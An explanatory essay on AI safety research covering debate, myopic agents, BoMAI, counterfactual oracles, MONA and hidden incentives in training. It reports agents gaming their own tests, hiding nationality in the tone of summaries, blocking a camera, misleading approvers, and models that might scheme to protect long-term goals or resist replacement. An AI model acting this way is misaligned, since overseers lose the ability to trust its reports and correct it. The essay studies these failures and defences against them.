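This is the reward that action a would produce if Z took the values it would have had under a default action ā. An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could use that variable to get more reward. In a causal diagram, this requires a path from the action through the variable to the reward. Fixing Z at its default values removes every path from the action to Z, so the agent has no such incentive over Z.

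In the simplest test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short one. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so it takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short one. The agent can therefore respond to changes in the person's position (Z) but has no reason to cause them, which is roughly how an assistant should treat preferences that change on their own.

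With inaction as the default, this method rates conspiracy theories as Bob would if the system did nothing. They score −100 each time, so the system never shows them. Carroll and colleagues classify this approach under natural shifts, and it has the same weakness: an assistant can push Derek into poetry even when it has no incentive to change his preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues recognise that removing the incentive is safe only if Z is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to harm it. They tested this in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they showed users the same topics more often. A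 personal assistant that talks to someone every day is probably more like this recommender than like the agent in the ice-cream test.

The calculation also requires estimating how the person would have changed under the default action. Experiments alone can't generally identify the effects involved beyond a single step. Designers can simulate a default policy, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold Z at its current value. Holding Z fixed is simplest, but it works only if the person would change little while the plan runs, which brings back the assumption of fixed preferences. If part of Z is hidden from the agent, as people's preferences usually are, the designers have to know or model that part.

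### A judge who changes during a debate

Some methods of oversight rely on people's judgement staying the same. In debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judge checks a small part of the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers yes-or-no questions. In the version meant to capture the fuzziness of human judgement, each question has a fixed probability of a "yes", and the answers are independent.

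Debater A does a long task step by step. When a step needs human judgement, A states the probability p̂_t that a person would say yes. For example, A might claim that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in a study of caffeine and learning. Debater B can challenge one step. A verifier then asks raters that question many times, and rejects A's claim if the proportion who say yes, p̂_O, differs from p̂_t by 1/(4d) or more. Here d is 150K, rounded up, and K limits how much the probability of the final answer can change when the judge's probabilities change.

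If p_t is the true probability of a yes, an honest debater passes the check with high probability because

$$|\hat p_O-\hat p_t|\;\le\;|\hat p_O-p_t|+|p_t-\hat p_t|\;<\;\frac{1}{8d}+\frac{1}{8d}=\frac{1}{4d}$$

Both terms in the middle are sampling errors around the same p_t. If A learned from raters whose probability was p_t and the verifier asks raters whose probability is p′_t, the bound becomes

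$$|\hat p_O-\hat p_t|\;\le\;|\hat p_O-p'_t|+|p'_t-p_t|+|p_t-\hat p_t|$$

The two sampling errors may add up to the whole tolerance, so any shift in judgement removes the guarantee. If the shift is at least 1/(2d), an honest debater very probably loses when challenged. With K = 1, this threshold is a third of a percentage point.

A judge who tires can cause such a shift during the check. With K = 1, the proof requires about 20 million answers to the challenged question, which would take one person over six years at ten seconds each. A large group could finish sooner, and a practical version would probably use fewer answers and a wider tolerance. But if the chance of a yes falls during the check, the proportion of yes answers will be close to the average chance over that period, which may differ from what A learned. Replacing the judges can cause a similar shift suddenly. Collecting more answers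 doesn't help in either case, because it only estimates the changed probability more precisely. If a judge learns from earlier questions, her answers may no longer be independent, and then the bound on the verifier's sampling error doesn't apply.

The final answer can tolerate more change than the check does. By the definition of K, if every judgement shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. Designers who knew δ could widen the check's tolerance to allow for it. A dishonest debater could then misstate each judgement by up to about 2δ, which could raise the probability of accepting a false claim from 1/3 to 1/3 + 2Kδ. Ignoring sampling error, this stays below 1/2 if Kδ is less than 1/12. The debate could therefore tolerate a shift of about eight percentage points with K = 1, but less than one with K = 10.

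A wider tolerance doesn't determine whose judgement should count. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer in terms of the oracle, so replacing the judge can change which answer is correct, much as Alice's later request changes what it means to help her. In their proposal, people give judgements only during training. After deployment, users trust A's answer unless B objects, and both debaters rely on what they learned about human judgement during training. If people's judgement changes after that, the debate can't reveal the change.

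*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses another problem, in which a dishonest debater hides an error where neither side can find it. For example, the debater might claim that a large composite number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and deny that any range contains one. Both debaters can show that the claim is false, but neither can find a factor. In the new protocol, a prover divides its claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover then chooses a claim to examine further and states whether its probability is too high or too low. The human judges only the last claim, and the model assumes that the human always gives the same answer to the same question.

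An honest prover has an expected payoff of at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

if it can answer all the smaller claims and divide the original one suitably. Here d is the number of times it divides the claim, and ρ limits how much errors in the smaller claims can affect the claim they support. An earlier version of the paper defined this limit with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The corrected version uses each claim's overall probability. For a majority verdict on a drug that two-thirds of studies support, the paper gives ρ = 4. With d = 3, the guaranteed payoff is 1/256, or about 0.004.

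The judge's answer directly affects the last part of that payoff. If she reverses her earlier answer with probability ε, the prover's expected payoff can fall by up to ε. Honesty could therefore lose its guaranteed advantage if 0.4 per cent of her answers changed. The paper leaves systematic human error to future work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with one prover and no opponent, but these also rely on an oracle.

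Designers could measure changes in judgement by asking the same questions in different periods. Suppose the share of raters who find a flaw in the caffeine study falls from 75 to 70 per cent. An ordinary statistical test would need about 1,250 independent answers from each period to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. A change of a third of a percentage point would be enough to defeat an honest debater when K = 1, but detecting it would take about 265,000 answers from each period.

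## Episodes and the guarantees of myopic agents

Carroll and colleagues found that an agent planning over a short enough period may have no reason to change what people want. Designers of myopic agents apply the same idea to power in general. An agent whose objective counts only the reward in one episode gains nothing from resources or influence it could use only after the episode ends. How much protection this gives depends on where the episode ends, and researchers use "episode" to mean three different things.

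### Three meanings of "episode"

"Episode" can mean the period over which the agent's objective sums reward, the time between resets of the world, or one run of the agent's process. In a simple video game, all three end together. For the maintenance agent from the earlier sections, they could have different lengths. Suppose its objective counts reward until midnight, the engineer restores the server from a clean image every Sunday, and the agent's process restarts every four hours with an empty context.

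The reward window determines whether the agent repairs a degraded server. At 7 p.m., the agent repairs it because the objective still counts the benefit, even though the session ends at 8 p.m. and the benefit comes in a later session. At 11 p.m. on a Tuesday, the agent leaves the server alone, as it did in the last hour of its daily shift, although the next restore is now days away.

A complete reset can have the same effect as counting reward only over a short window. If a midnight restore undid everything the agent could affect, nothing it did on Monday could change Tuesday's reward, so an agent that maximised reward over a whole year would behave as if only the current day counted. But if anything survives the restore, such as a stored note or a scheduled job on another machine, the agent with the year-long objective may have a reason to leave it there, while an agent whose window ends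 at midnight does not. Restarting the process neither undoes the agent's effects on the world nor stops the objective from counting later reward.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) draws a related distinction between two kinds of training episode. The "incentivized episode" is the period over which training actively pressures a model to optimise. It may differ from the "intuitive episode", the unit people would naturally call an episode, such as a conversation. A developer who trains a model on separate conversations therefore can't assume that training gives no weight to what happens after each one ends.

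### A short objective and a short-sighted system

Even if training counts only reward before midnight, the resulting system may have goals that extend past midnight. Suppose developers train two networks on the maintenance job. The first aims only for the day's reward. The second aims to keep the server running for years, and has inferred that it must score well each day to stay in use. Both can earn the same reward in training, so the developers can't tell from the scores which kind of network they have.

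Carlsmith describes two ways a model could acquire goals that extend beyond the incentivized episode. Such goals might arise for unrelated reasons and then give the model a motive to score well, or training might favour them because they provide this motive. The possibility of these routes does not establish how often training produces such goals.

A theorem avoids this gap if its agent calculates the best plan for a stated objective, because the agent's choices then follow from the objective by definition. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, works this way. For a trained network, we need separate evidence that it optimizes only for the reward in its window.

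### The sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed BoMAI as an exception to the rule that a sufficiently capable agent would take control of its own reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, BoMAI prints text for the operator, who types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the world-model ν that it considers most probable given its whole history. It then follows the policy π with the highest expected reward for the rest of that episode:

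$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{j'=j}^{m-1} r_{(i,j')}\;\Big|\;h\Big]$$

Here h is the history, i is the episode, j is the current step and m is the number of steps in an episode. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions so that BoMAI can learn from them. The chance of this falls towards zero as the amount BoMAI expects to learn decreases. If BoMAI's set of models includes the true world, it eventually earns at least about as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

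The argument that BoMAI has no use for outside power rests on four premises:

| Premise | Boundary it relies on |
|---|---|
| BoMAI chooses actions only for the current episode's reward | The end of the reward window |
| Its actions can't affect the outside world while the door is closed | The walls of the room |
| Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to 0 | The door, which closes the reward window |
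| BoMAI's world-model reflects these facts | None |

If all four hold, any effect on the outside world comes too late to change a reward that BoMAI counts.

BoMAI's room matters because a short window may not be enough by itself. Suppose an agent can earn 0.6 per step honestly, or spend 100 steps earning nothing while it takes over the system that issues its rewards, then earn 1 per step. If it can act on the outside world during the episode, the takeover earns more in total than honesty whenever the window is longer than 250 steps. In BoMAI's room, a takeover that requires leaving the room never earns more, however long the window is, because every step after the door opens earns 0.

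BoMAI keeps its memory between episodes, and the argument does not require the world to reset. The operator may act on one episode's answer and return to a room changed by that action. The objection that deployed agents never reset therefore applies to this theorem only if it means that their reward windows never close. A more direct problem is that an agent with credentials for live servers violates the second premise as soon as it issues a command that changes something.

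Building such a room would be hard even for an agent that only talks. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter sketch a glass booth inside two layers of near-vacuum and concrete, with a Faraday cage to block radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, and explosives destroy the apparatus if the pressure in either vacuum rises.

### Getting the agent to believe in the boundary

The fourth premise is the hardest to secure. BoMAI's rewards are numbers in a computer's memory, and somebody could change them after the operator leaves. BoMAI might therefore hypothesize that its reward is whatever the operator types, or that it is whatever the memory eventually contains. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit the history equally well. Under the second, BoMAI would have reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later raised the stored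 numbers.

Since experience can't distinguish the hypotheses, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter rely on BoMAI's prior to do so. They represent each world-model as a program that may use only ℓ cells of memory to calculate what happens during an episode, but unlimited memory between episodes. The program's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1, so programs that need more memory during an episode get less weight. A correct model can treat the outside world as frozen while the door is closed and update it afterwards. A model in which outside events affect the episode's rewards has to simulate some of those events during the episode, which should take extra memory.

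They call a world-model benign if the rewards it predicts correspond to something in the real world that does not depend on the outside effects of that episode's actions. Their Space Requirements Assumption is that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more episode memory than the true model μ. Under this assumption, they prove that

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}\Pr\big[\exists i_0\;\forall i>i_0:\ \hat\nu^{(i)}\text{ is benign}\big]=1$$

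where ν̂^(i) is the model BoMAI uses in episode i. The proof combines the assumption with two other facts. BoMAI's chosen model eventually becomes accurate about what BoMAI will see if it follows its own policy. And as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on models that use no more episode memory than μ approaches 1. An accurate model that uses no more memory than μ must be benign, because the assumption excludes the alternative.

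For example, suppose the tampering model needs ten more cells than the true one and the two are otherwise equally likely. Its weight is then about a thousandth of the true model's with β = 0.5, and one ten-billionth with β = 0.1. These ratios never change if the two models always make the same predictions. But if the tampering model needed ten fewer cells, its weight would exceed the true model's by the same factors, and a smaller β would make this worse. The penalty therefore helps only if the tampering model needs more cells, as assumed.

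A severe penalty also slows learning. If a crude, wrong model needs 100 fewer cells than the true one, β = 0.1 favours it by a factor of 10^100 in prior weight. BoMAI may keep using it until the evidence favours the true model by the same factor, which takes about 332 bits. The theorem allows this because it sets no limit on when BoMAI must start using benign models.

The paper's evidence for the assumption comes from ten simulated control tasks on a public leaderboard. Agents for larger tasks tended to use wider neural networks. For example, one task with two state variables used 20 units, while two tasks with 24 state variables each used 400 and 1,600. This is weak support because the tasks are unrelated, whereas the assumption is about how a model of the room differs from a model of the same room plus some of the world outside.

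*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* argues informally that, before its theorem applies, the mentor could demonstrate many times that an open door means no more reward, so BoMAI would probably learn this long before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This seems plausible, but it is a prediction about the order in which a hypothetical agent learns things. The formal result is again about what probably happens in the limit.

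An unambitious agent can still do harm. BoMAI tries to convince the operator, and whether an answer is correct matters to it only as far as he can tell. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter regard such deception as a fault that people could correct by trial and error. That is optimistic if acting on a bad answer has irreversible effects, because BoMAI has no reason to avoid harm outside the room. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens the outside world unless the operator rewards it. They argue that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, so he could defeat the threat by doing nothing when he leaves, but this makes safety depend on his judgement as well as on the room.

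### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer

An AI that predicts share prices for investors can't be confined the way BoMAI is, because the investors act on its predictions before anyone knows whether they were right. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

Suppose someone asks the oracle for the value of F, a company's share price in three months. With a small probability, an erasure event E occurs. An automatic system then hides the answer o, waits three months and scores it. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. If the score is minus the squared error, the expected reward is

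$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid o]=-\Pr(E)\Big(\mathrm{Var}(F\mid E)+\big(\mathbb{E}[F\mid E]-o\big)^2\Big)$$

Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so the answer can't affect F. The oracle therefore does best by reporting E[F | E], the price it expects if nobody reads its answer. Manipulating readers can't increase its reward, because the reward is 0 whenever there are readers.

| Premise | Boundary it relies on |
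|---|---|
| The oracle counts only the reward for the current question | The end of the reward window |
| If people are going to read the answer, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down first | The end of the window and the session |
| After an erasure, the answer stays hidden until the scoring is over | The separation between the answer and the world |
| The oracle can't influence the erasure or the scoring | None |

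To see why the first premise matters, suppose the chance of erasure is 1 per cent, scores lie between 0 and 1, and the oracle counts its reward over 1,000 questions. A manipulative first answer might persuade readers to weaken the scoring system, raising every later score by 0.5. The system would score about ten of the later answers, so the oracle would gain about 4.9 on average. Its expected loss on the first question would be at most 0.01. Shutting the oracle down after each question doesn't prevent this if its objective still counts reward from later sessions.

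The third premise fails if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle may then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking the question again. This rule would be hard to enforce for a model that runs as many copies, because other copies might already be answering similar questions for other people.

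They tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, a company's profit depended only on its place in the list. If people read it, the profit was 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones. An oracle rewarded for accuracy when people read its answer could predict 10.5, because publishing that prediction would raise the profit to 10.5.

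The oracle's answers are therefore useful only when a world without them is informative. For example, the oracle can learn whether a treatment works only if someone tests the treatment even after the answer is erased. The oracle also learns only from erased questions, so at an erasure rate of 1 per cent it learns from about 100 of every 10,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model that the oracle uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the boundary exists only in that model.

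Armstrong and O'Rourke also consider an oracle that chooses from a short list of safe answers. It relies on a short reward window too. Even if every five-bit message is safe, two of them together allow 1,024 combinations, some of which could be dangerous. An oracle that counts reward across both questions has a reason to send a dangerous message in two halves. Two separate oracles might do the same unless people can score the first answer before they ask for the second.

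### Approval in place of foresight

Agents that work on live systems need neither a sealed room nor hidden answers under the method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent acts over many steps, but training judges each step separately. For an action a in state s, it uses the reward

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a)=r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

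The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In practice, developers can cut each run into one-step episodes before they update the network. The reward window then lasts one step, but the session continues and the world does not reset.

The server example shows how approval can replace foresight. Without approval, a one-step agent leaves a degraded server alone. Suppose the engineer's approval of each action equals her estimate of the discounted reward in later hours, which is 82.6 after a repair and 59.4 after waiting. Adding the immediate rewards of 0 and 4 gives totals of 82.6 and 63.4, so the agent repairs the server. She could underestimate the advantage of repairing by as much as 19, and the agent would still make the repair.

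Now suppose the agent could spend an hour disabling an alarm to collect undeserved reward the next day. Ordinary reinforcement learning would count the next day's reward in favour of this action. MONA would count it only if the engineer approved of the action when the agent took it.

Theorem 3.1 states this in terms of control incentives, the kind of incentive that path-specific objectives are meant to remove. Let s_i be the state that action a_i produces. When choosing a_i, a MONA agent has a control incentive over s_i and the two rewards for that step, but not over any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over all of them. The proof for the ordinary agent uses the path

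$$a_i\to s_i\to s_{i+1}\to\cdots\to s_j\to r_j$$

which leads from the action to every later reward. A MONA agent's objective contains only the rewards for the current step, and in the causal diagram no arrow runs back to these from later states.

The theorem therefore requires that training count only one step's reward and that the approval for that step not depend on what happens later. If the engineer waited a day and based her approval on the result, the diagram would need an arrow from later states to r^A, and the agent would again have an incentive to control those states.

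### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In the first, the agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The code's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, with ten training runs for each method.

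After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The setting is less natural because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

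The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The correct answer agreed with the applicant's cash flow in 70 per cent of cases and with nationality in all of them. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

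In five runs of each method, MONA scored about 0.4 and ordinary training scored higher. Both methods kept the penalty for mentioning nationality below 0.002 out of 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's did not. The ordinary agent had conveyed nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

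The researchers think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, and that this reluctance shaped what it tried during training. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still hid it in the tone, so the penalty may not be what taught the agent to hide its reasoning.

The third setting was a 4 by 4 grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step, and an episode lasted at most 50 steps. The episode was meant to end after one box, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push both in. This would earn 1.5 even if it took all 50 steps, while the intended behaviour would earn less than 1.

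The agent pushed in one box when it had a one-step window and accurate approval, but it learned to block the camera when the window was longer. Neural networks showed the same difference, averaged over ten trials of each method. Under MONA, a network that began by always blocking the camera learned to stop blocking it. However, the approval came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so this test does not show that an overseer could work out the right approval for an unfamiliar task.

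### Misleading the approver, and other gaps

Under Theorem 3.1, the agent still has an incentive to control its current approval, so it can benefit from making an action sound more useful than it is. An approver who sees only part of the work can make the same errors as the raters Lang and colleagues studied. MONA removes only the incentive to prepare now to mislead the approver later. Letting the agent explain its action may help the approver judge it, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that this can also make one-step deception more likely.

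MONA also does not prevent other single-step tricks. In the programming test, the agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to evaluate. If an agent writes and runs a long script in one action, the program counts this as one step, even if the script changes hundreds of files.

An agent with a short window may also stumble on a longer harmful plan if the plan's first step looks good. An agent with a longer window doesn't always earn more, either. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The theorem covers only the incentives that training creates, so a network could still pursue long-term goals it acquired in some other way. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models trained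 to predict one word piece at a time already write coherent paragraphs.

Approval based on outcomes brings back the original problem. In the loan setting, the researchers gave a summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as approval. The MONA agent then learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy. A prediction market could have the same effect, because traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. An overseer who relied on their forecast would reward the trick without knowing about it.

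In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested approval from two learned classifiers in the camera setting. One estimated the probability of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability of blocking the camera. The difference between the two probabilities served as approval.

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
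| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | About 1 million |
| MONA, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | About 1 million |
| MONA, best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% | 1,536 |

The first two rows come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the published contrast without repeating the full experiment. The agent in the last row usually failed the task. Its zero is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, since an agent that has barely learned to push a box may not have learned to cheat either. Heath describes the experiments as small pilots and attributes the poor performance to too little optimisation.

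### Whether approval can supply enough foresight

A natural objection to myopic agents is that useful long tasks require planning. A one-step agent with no guidance won't repair a degraded server, let alone carry out a month-long software project. MONA addresses this by letting the plan come from the overseer, who only has to recognise a useful step, which is often easier than thinking of one.

This can produce an agent that does better than the overseer. Suppose an expert would earn a reward of 8 from a task after choosing action A and 6 after choosing B, but picks each half the time, for an average of 7. If her approval accurately reflects these values, MONA always chooses A and earns at least 8. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that when approval equals the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the MONA agent's expected reward is at least as high as the expert's.

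They also prove that ideal approval would make MONA's policy optimal for the original reward. This counters the claim that one-step training can never produce long-term competence, but it doesn't show that MONA can be both safe and optimal. If the original reward is wrong, the optimal policy may be the reward hack that MONA is supposed to prevent. In the camera setting, approval that led to the highest measured reward would have to favour blocking the camera.

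MONA's performance suffers most when a good plan looks bad to everyone who could approve it. In AlphaGo's 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, experts first took the program's Move 37 for a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who shared their first opinion would have withheld approval, so MONA would probably not have learned the move. Rewarding the outcome is safe in Go because the game has an exact rule for who wins. In a task without such a rule, an overseer may be unable to tell a brilliant plan from one that exploits an error in the reward.

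Developers can compromise by training an agent on reward from several steps and using approval to account for later effects. In the camera setting, agents with poorer approval needed a longer window to do the task well. The window could be longer before agents began to cheat when blocking the camera took more boxes. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many steps its worst reward hack would take, so they would have to guess and leave a margin. In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought people could still detect and correct most reward hacking, so they advised against using MONA for most systems. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusted the monitor to catch them all.

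## How training can reward influence on later episodes

Some training procedures favour networks that give up reward in one episode to earn more in the next. This can happen even when each learning step counts only the current episode's reward.

Suppose the maintenance agent can take an action that costs it 1 unit of reward in the current shift and adds 3 to the next. The action might be clearing out old logs, or persuading the engineer to relax her checks. Let x_t be 1 if the agent takes the action in shift t and 0 if it doesn't, so the action changes that shift's reward by 3x_{t−1} − x_t. If developers train the agent by policy gradient and credit each shift separately, the average update is proportional to

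$$\mathbb{E}\big[(3x_{t-1}-x_t)\,\nabla\log\pi(x_t)\big]=0-\nabla p$$

where π(x_t) is the probability of the choice the agent made and p is the probability that it takes the action. The 3 units contribute nothing on average, because a good start to the shift reinforces whichever choice the agent happens to make, and these effects cancel. Only the cost remains, so training makes the action rarer. Carlsmith wondered in *Scheming AIs* whether an unexpectedly good episode might reinforce the policy that led to it. For a plain policy gradient, the zero in this equation rules that out on average.

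Now suppose the developers run many agents for 100 shifts each and keep the one with the highest total reward. An agent that always takes the action loses 100 in reward and gains 3 × 99 = 297, so it finishes 197 ahead of an agent that never takes it. With the same rewards as before, this procedure therefore selects for the action that the other procedure trains away.

### Playing against a past self

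Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a minimal test for this effect. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action, which it can't see:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating on the current step but lowers the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Because the discount factor is 0, a learner that is as myopic as its designers intend should defect. A learner that mostly cooperates fails the test.

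Ordinary policy-gradient learners almost always passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when T was small, even though each learner still had a discount factor of 0.

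A second test used no reinforcement learning. A predictor could make one bad prediction, which added at least 0.25 to its expected squared error but made another quantity perfectly predictable on the next step. Ordinary training passed this test too, but population-based training often failed it.

One might think that population-based training fails only because it scores learners over a longer period. But it also failed when T was 1 and the score was the reward on a single step. To see why, let q_C be the share of cooperating steps that follow a cooperation, and q_D the share of defecting steps that do. The average rewards are then q_C − 1 for cooperating and q_D − 1/2 for defecting, so cooperating looks better whenever

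$$q_C-q_D>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

If learners seldom change their behaviour, each learner's current action usually matches its previous one, so the difference is close to 1. For example, in a group of five cooperators, one that switches to defecting earns 1/2, and the procedure replaces another member with a copy of it. Two steps after the switch, both defectors earn −1/2 and rank last.

The same correlation can mislead Q-learning even without a population. Krueger and colleagues tested a version that chose its action at random a tenth of the time and estimated each action's value by averaging its past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs it mostly cooperated, and it still did so in runs of 50,000 steps. A chance defection after repeated cooperation earns 1/2 and can make defecting look better. But if the agent then keeps defecting, it earns −1/2 each time until its estimate for defecting falls and it goes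 back to cooperating.

To get this result, the researchers had to give the agent one invented memory of a defection that had earned −1/2 and set its previous action to "cooperate". Without these steps, it always learned to defect. Because the start was contrived, the result is weak evidence about how often Q-learning fails in practice, but it does show that a discount factor of 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

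The result also depends on the hidden state. If the agent could see its previous action, Q-learning would keep separate estimates for the two rows of the table, and defecting is better by 1/2 in both. Q-learning's convergence proof assumes that the agent can see the state. Seeing the state would not fix population-based training, which would still give learners credit for what they inherited from their own earlier actions.

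### Swapping environments between learners

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then takes the loss itself, while the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, and the procedure compares the two learners. In the maintenance example, an agent that took the action would lose 1 and a rival would gain 3.

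Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent settled into mostly cooperating. Swapping worked less well with 10 learners and an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Swapping did not help in a simulated news recommender. Users became more interested in whatever topic the system put first, and came back more often if they liked it. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, population-based training caused more change at accuracies above 60 per cent and less at low accuracies. The learners apparently had to be fairly good at the task before selection could exploit their influence on users.

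Krueger and colleagues think swapping was unsuitable there because the copies diverged, so the best recommendations for one copy could be wrong for another. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect each other. This is harder to arrange for a live server than for a test server, because an engineer can't clone the customers who use it. The swapped agents must also be the ones that selection compares. If one model runs in all ten copies, it still receives every benefit it leaves behind, so a developer who compares its total with another model's still rewards the investment.

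### What counts as one episode in current training

Developers need to know where an episode ends to tell whether training rewards influence on later episodes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward, which may not match a transcript. For example, if a model does a task and then earns a separate reward for confessing whether it cheated, the transcript contains two episodes. Several transcripts that contribute to a single reward make up one episode.

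The period that training directly rewards can be no longer than the training run. In an example from *Scheming AIs*, a six-month run lasts from January to July, so no update can depend on what an action causes after July. Developers can also lengthen an episode by accident. If they edit old rewards, they may reward a model for keeping its past scores high.

Some researchers link episodes on purpose. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) gives a language model several attempts at the same task. The environment resets before each attempt and keeps the same rules, but the transcripts of all earlier attempts stay in the model's context. An exploratory first attempt might lower reward by 1 but teach the model something that adds 3 on the second, as in the maintenance example. The method assigns credit across attempts to encourage this kind of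 exploration. Because the environment resets, only the transcripts connect one attempt with the next. In a deployment where altered files or users' opinions also carry over, assigning credit this way would also reward the model for changing them.

Training can also continue after deployment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) simulated this by repeatedly training models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, collecting new ratings after each update. The models included Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is now old. The training led to manipulation and deception. But manipulating a user can improve a rating within the same conversation, so the result doesn't show that a model learned to give up reward in one conversation to gain more in a later one.

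Developers also apply selection when they choose which version of a model to release. If one version in 1,000 gives up current reward to influence later episodes, choosing the best of 16 versions raises the chance of releasing such a model to at most 1.6 per cent. Population-based training selects repeatedly, so a trait that starts in one learner in 1,000 could spread to most of the population in ten rounds. This supports Carlsmith's view that occasional choices by researchers exert much weaker pressure than the training algorithm.

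Redwood Research warns that developers who keep discarding models that visibly chase reward may end up with a model that gives up reward whenever this helps it stay in use. Whether this happens depends on how many such models there are to begin with and whether the developers' tests can catch them.

### Goals that no reward asked for

A model could care about later episodes even if neither training nor selection ever rewarded it for influencing them. The main version of the argument in *Scheming AIs* has four premises:

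1. A goal about the current episode and a goal about all time can earn the same reward in training.
2. Something other than reward favours the longer goal.
3. Training doesn't remove the longer goal before the model understands how its training works.
4. A model with this understanding scores well in order to protect its goal.

If all four hold, the finished model behaves well in each episode for the sake of later ones.

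Carlsmith's example for the first premise resembles the two maintenance networks in the previous section. Developers reward a model for the gold coins it collects in ten minutes, but its goal may be to collect coins over all time. Its behaviour shows this only if it can give up coins now to get more later.

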